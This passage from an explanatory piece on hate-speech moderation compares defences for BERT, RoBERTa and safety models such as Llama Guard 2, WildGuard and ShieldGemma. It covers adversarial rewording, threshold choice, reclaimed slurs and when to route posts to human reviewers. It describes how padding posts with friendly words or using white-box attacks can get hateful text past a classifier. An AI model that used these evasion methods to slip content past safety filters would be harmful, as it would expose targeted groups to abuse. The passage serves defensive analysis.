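| BERT, ToxiGen | 0.2 (82.3) | 29.1 (81.4) | 35.0 (83.2) | 45.3 (82.9) |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 0.0 (86.2) | 29.8 (85.5) | 38.7 (86.9) | 58.9 (86.5) |

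Data augmentation was the best defence on ToxiGen, and it didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary texts there. On Jigsaw, it lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary texts by 10.9 points. Toxic comments made up only 8 percent of that test set, too few to explain the drop, so RoBERTa must have flagged more harmless ones. Adversarial training inside the model was unstable on Jigsaw. The table shows its best round, but one round later BERT's accuracy on reworded texts dropped from 42.7 to 10.9 percent, and RoBERTa's from 69.0 to 12.4 percent.

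The repair also helped some groups more than others. With two heads turned off, BERT recovered 49.7 points on reworded Jigsaw comments about Black people, 57.5 on those about white people and 90.0 on those about Hindus, though fewer than 30 comments were about Hindus. Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret such gaps as unequal protection. A simpler possible explanation for the Jigsaw gaps is that some groups' reworded comments were more often toxic, which would reduce their gains because only harmless texts recovered. If a third of the comments about Black people were toxic, BERT's average gain on harmless texts would produce almost exactly the reported 49.7 points.

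That explanation doesn't work for ToxiGen, where toxic texts also recovered. The smallest gain was 9.8 points, for texts about Chinese people, while the gains for texts about Native Americans were above 40 points for both models.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested the repaired classifiers with texts reworded to fool the original versions, not with new attacks. A white-box attacker could calculate new gradients with the heads switched off. Their tests of Llama Guard 2, a much larger safety model, suggest how much this could matter. Texts aimed at BERT or RoBERTa fooled Llama Guard 2 at most 15 percent of the time, but a direct attack on it succeeded 80 percent of the time. The gap might be smaller for a repaired BERT, which resembles the original far more than Llama Guard 2 does, but results from the old texts don't establish that the repair would survive a new attack.

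### Lowering the threshold

Lowering the threshold is the easiest defence to apply, because it needs no retraining or extra computation. The toy classifier shows the effect of lowering it from 0.5 to 0.44.

| Text | Hateful? | Score | Label at 0.5 | Label at 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROUP are RARE | yes | 0.475 | non-hate | hate |
| GROUP are INSULT FRIENDLY FRIENDLY | yes | 0.40 | non-hate | non-hate |
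| GROUP live near the station | no | 0.45 | non-hate | hate |

The lower threshold catches one of the two evasions but wrongly flags a neutral mention of GROUP, which scores $\sigma(-0.2) = 0.45$. If neutral mentions are 100 times as common as posts like "GROUP are RARE", each additional catch comes with 100 false positives. A threshold of 0.46 would separate these texts, but it would not separate the attack from "It is wrong to call GROUP RARE", which has the same score.

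Catching the padded post would require a threshold of 0.40 or lower, and its author could then add a third FRIENDLY, which lowers the score to 0.17. A post with none of the classifier's cues scores 0.27, so a threshold low enough to catch the new version would flag almost every ordinary post on the site.

Real classifiers face the same problem with reclaimed slurs, words that members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* tested eight language models and Perspective on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, and a majority vote classed about 59 percent of the uses as reclaimed. No system agreed reliably with these judgements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all posts.

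WildGuard, a safety model, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. A test containing only the derogatory posts would make it look almost perfect. WildGuard's developers built it to check conversations with chatbots, so the test was outside its main purpose. The annotators also had an advantage because they were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, whereas WildGuard received only the text.

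Changing the threshold would not solve the problem for OpenAI's omni-moderation either. Many derogatory posts with one of the slurs had hate scores near zero, while posts with reclaimed uses often had high scores. A threshold low enough to catch those derogatory posts would also flag many posts that community members considered harmless.

Changing a written policy can have much the same effect as moving a threshold. When the researchers changed the policy given to ShieldGemma, another safety model, to allow reclaimed language, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The larger fall for reclaimed posts is an improvement, but the researchers attribute the F1 gain mainly to lower scores overall and warn that the model may now miss more real hate.

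These errors particularly affect people that hate speech rules are meant to protect. The systems' accuracy and agreement were lowest on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

### When to ask a person

Sending a post to a human reviewer makes sense when the likely cost of an automatic mistake is greater than the cost of the review. Suppose the score $s$ is an accurate probability that the post is hateful. Let $c_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of publishing a hateful post, $c_{\text{false}}$ the cost of blocking a harmless one, and $r$ the cost of a review, including the reviewer's own mistakes. Publishing automatically has an expected cost of $s\,c_{\text{miss}}$, and blocking automatically has an expected cost of $(1-s)\,c_{\text{false}}$. Review is cheaper than either when

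$$\frac{r}{c_{\text{miss}}} < s < 1 - \frac{r}{c_{\text{false}}}.$$

If either mistake costs ten times as much as a review, posts with scores between 0.1 and 0.9 should go to a person. If a mistake costs two and a half times as much, the range shrinks to 0.4–0.6. If it costs less than twice as much, no posts should go to a person.

Sending even a narrow range of classifier scores to human reviewers can create a lot of work. If 2 percent of posts fall within that range on a site with a million posts a day, reviewing those 20,000 posts at 30 seconds each would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The reviewers also spend their days reading abuse, and each post stays either hidden or visible to readers until someone checks it.

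One reviewer per post may not be enough. Davidson and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about which tweets were hateful, so the verdict on a borderline post depends partly on who reviews it. Using three reviewers per post would triple the workload. For reclaimed slurs and coded language, reviewers also need to know how the community uses the words, and a platform may have few reviewers with that knowledge for each language and group.

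The formula works for ordinary uncertainty, but its main assumption, that a post's score is the probability that it is hateful, fails when authors reword posts to evade the classifier. Rewording can lower a post's score to 0.17 without making the post any less hateful. With a review range of 0.4–0.6, a reviewer would see "GROUP are RARE" but not the post with three FRIENDLYs.

Platforms therefore need other reasons to send a post for review. One is a large difference in score between versions of the same text, such as 0.475 for "GROUP are RARE" and 0.88 for "GROUP are INSULT", which suggests that the wording may be hiding hate speech. Another is user reports, which can reveal posts that every classifier missed, including insinuations and coded language, although users can also report harmless posts in bad faith.

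Reviewers can also check a random sample of posts that the classifier passed. This is a slow way to find individual evasions. If one passed post in 10,000 is hateful, a reviewer will read about 10,000 posts to find it, which takes about 83 hours at 30 seconds each. But a sample can help a platform estimate how much hate speech it misses, which it cannot learn from flagged posts.
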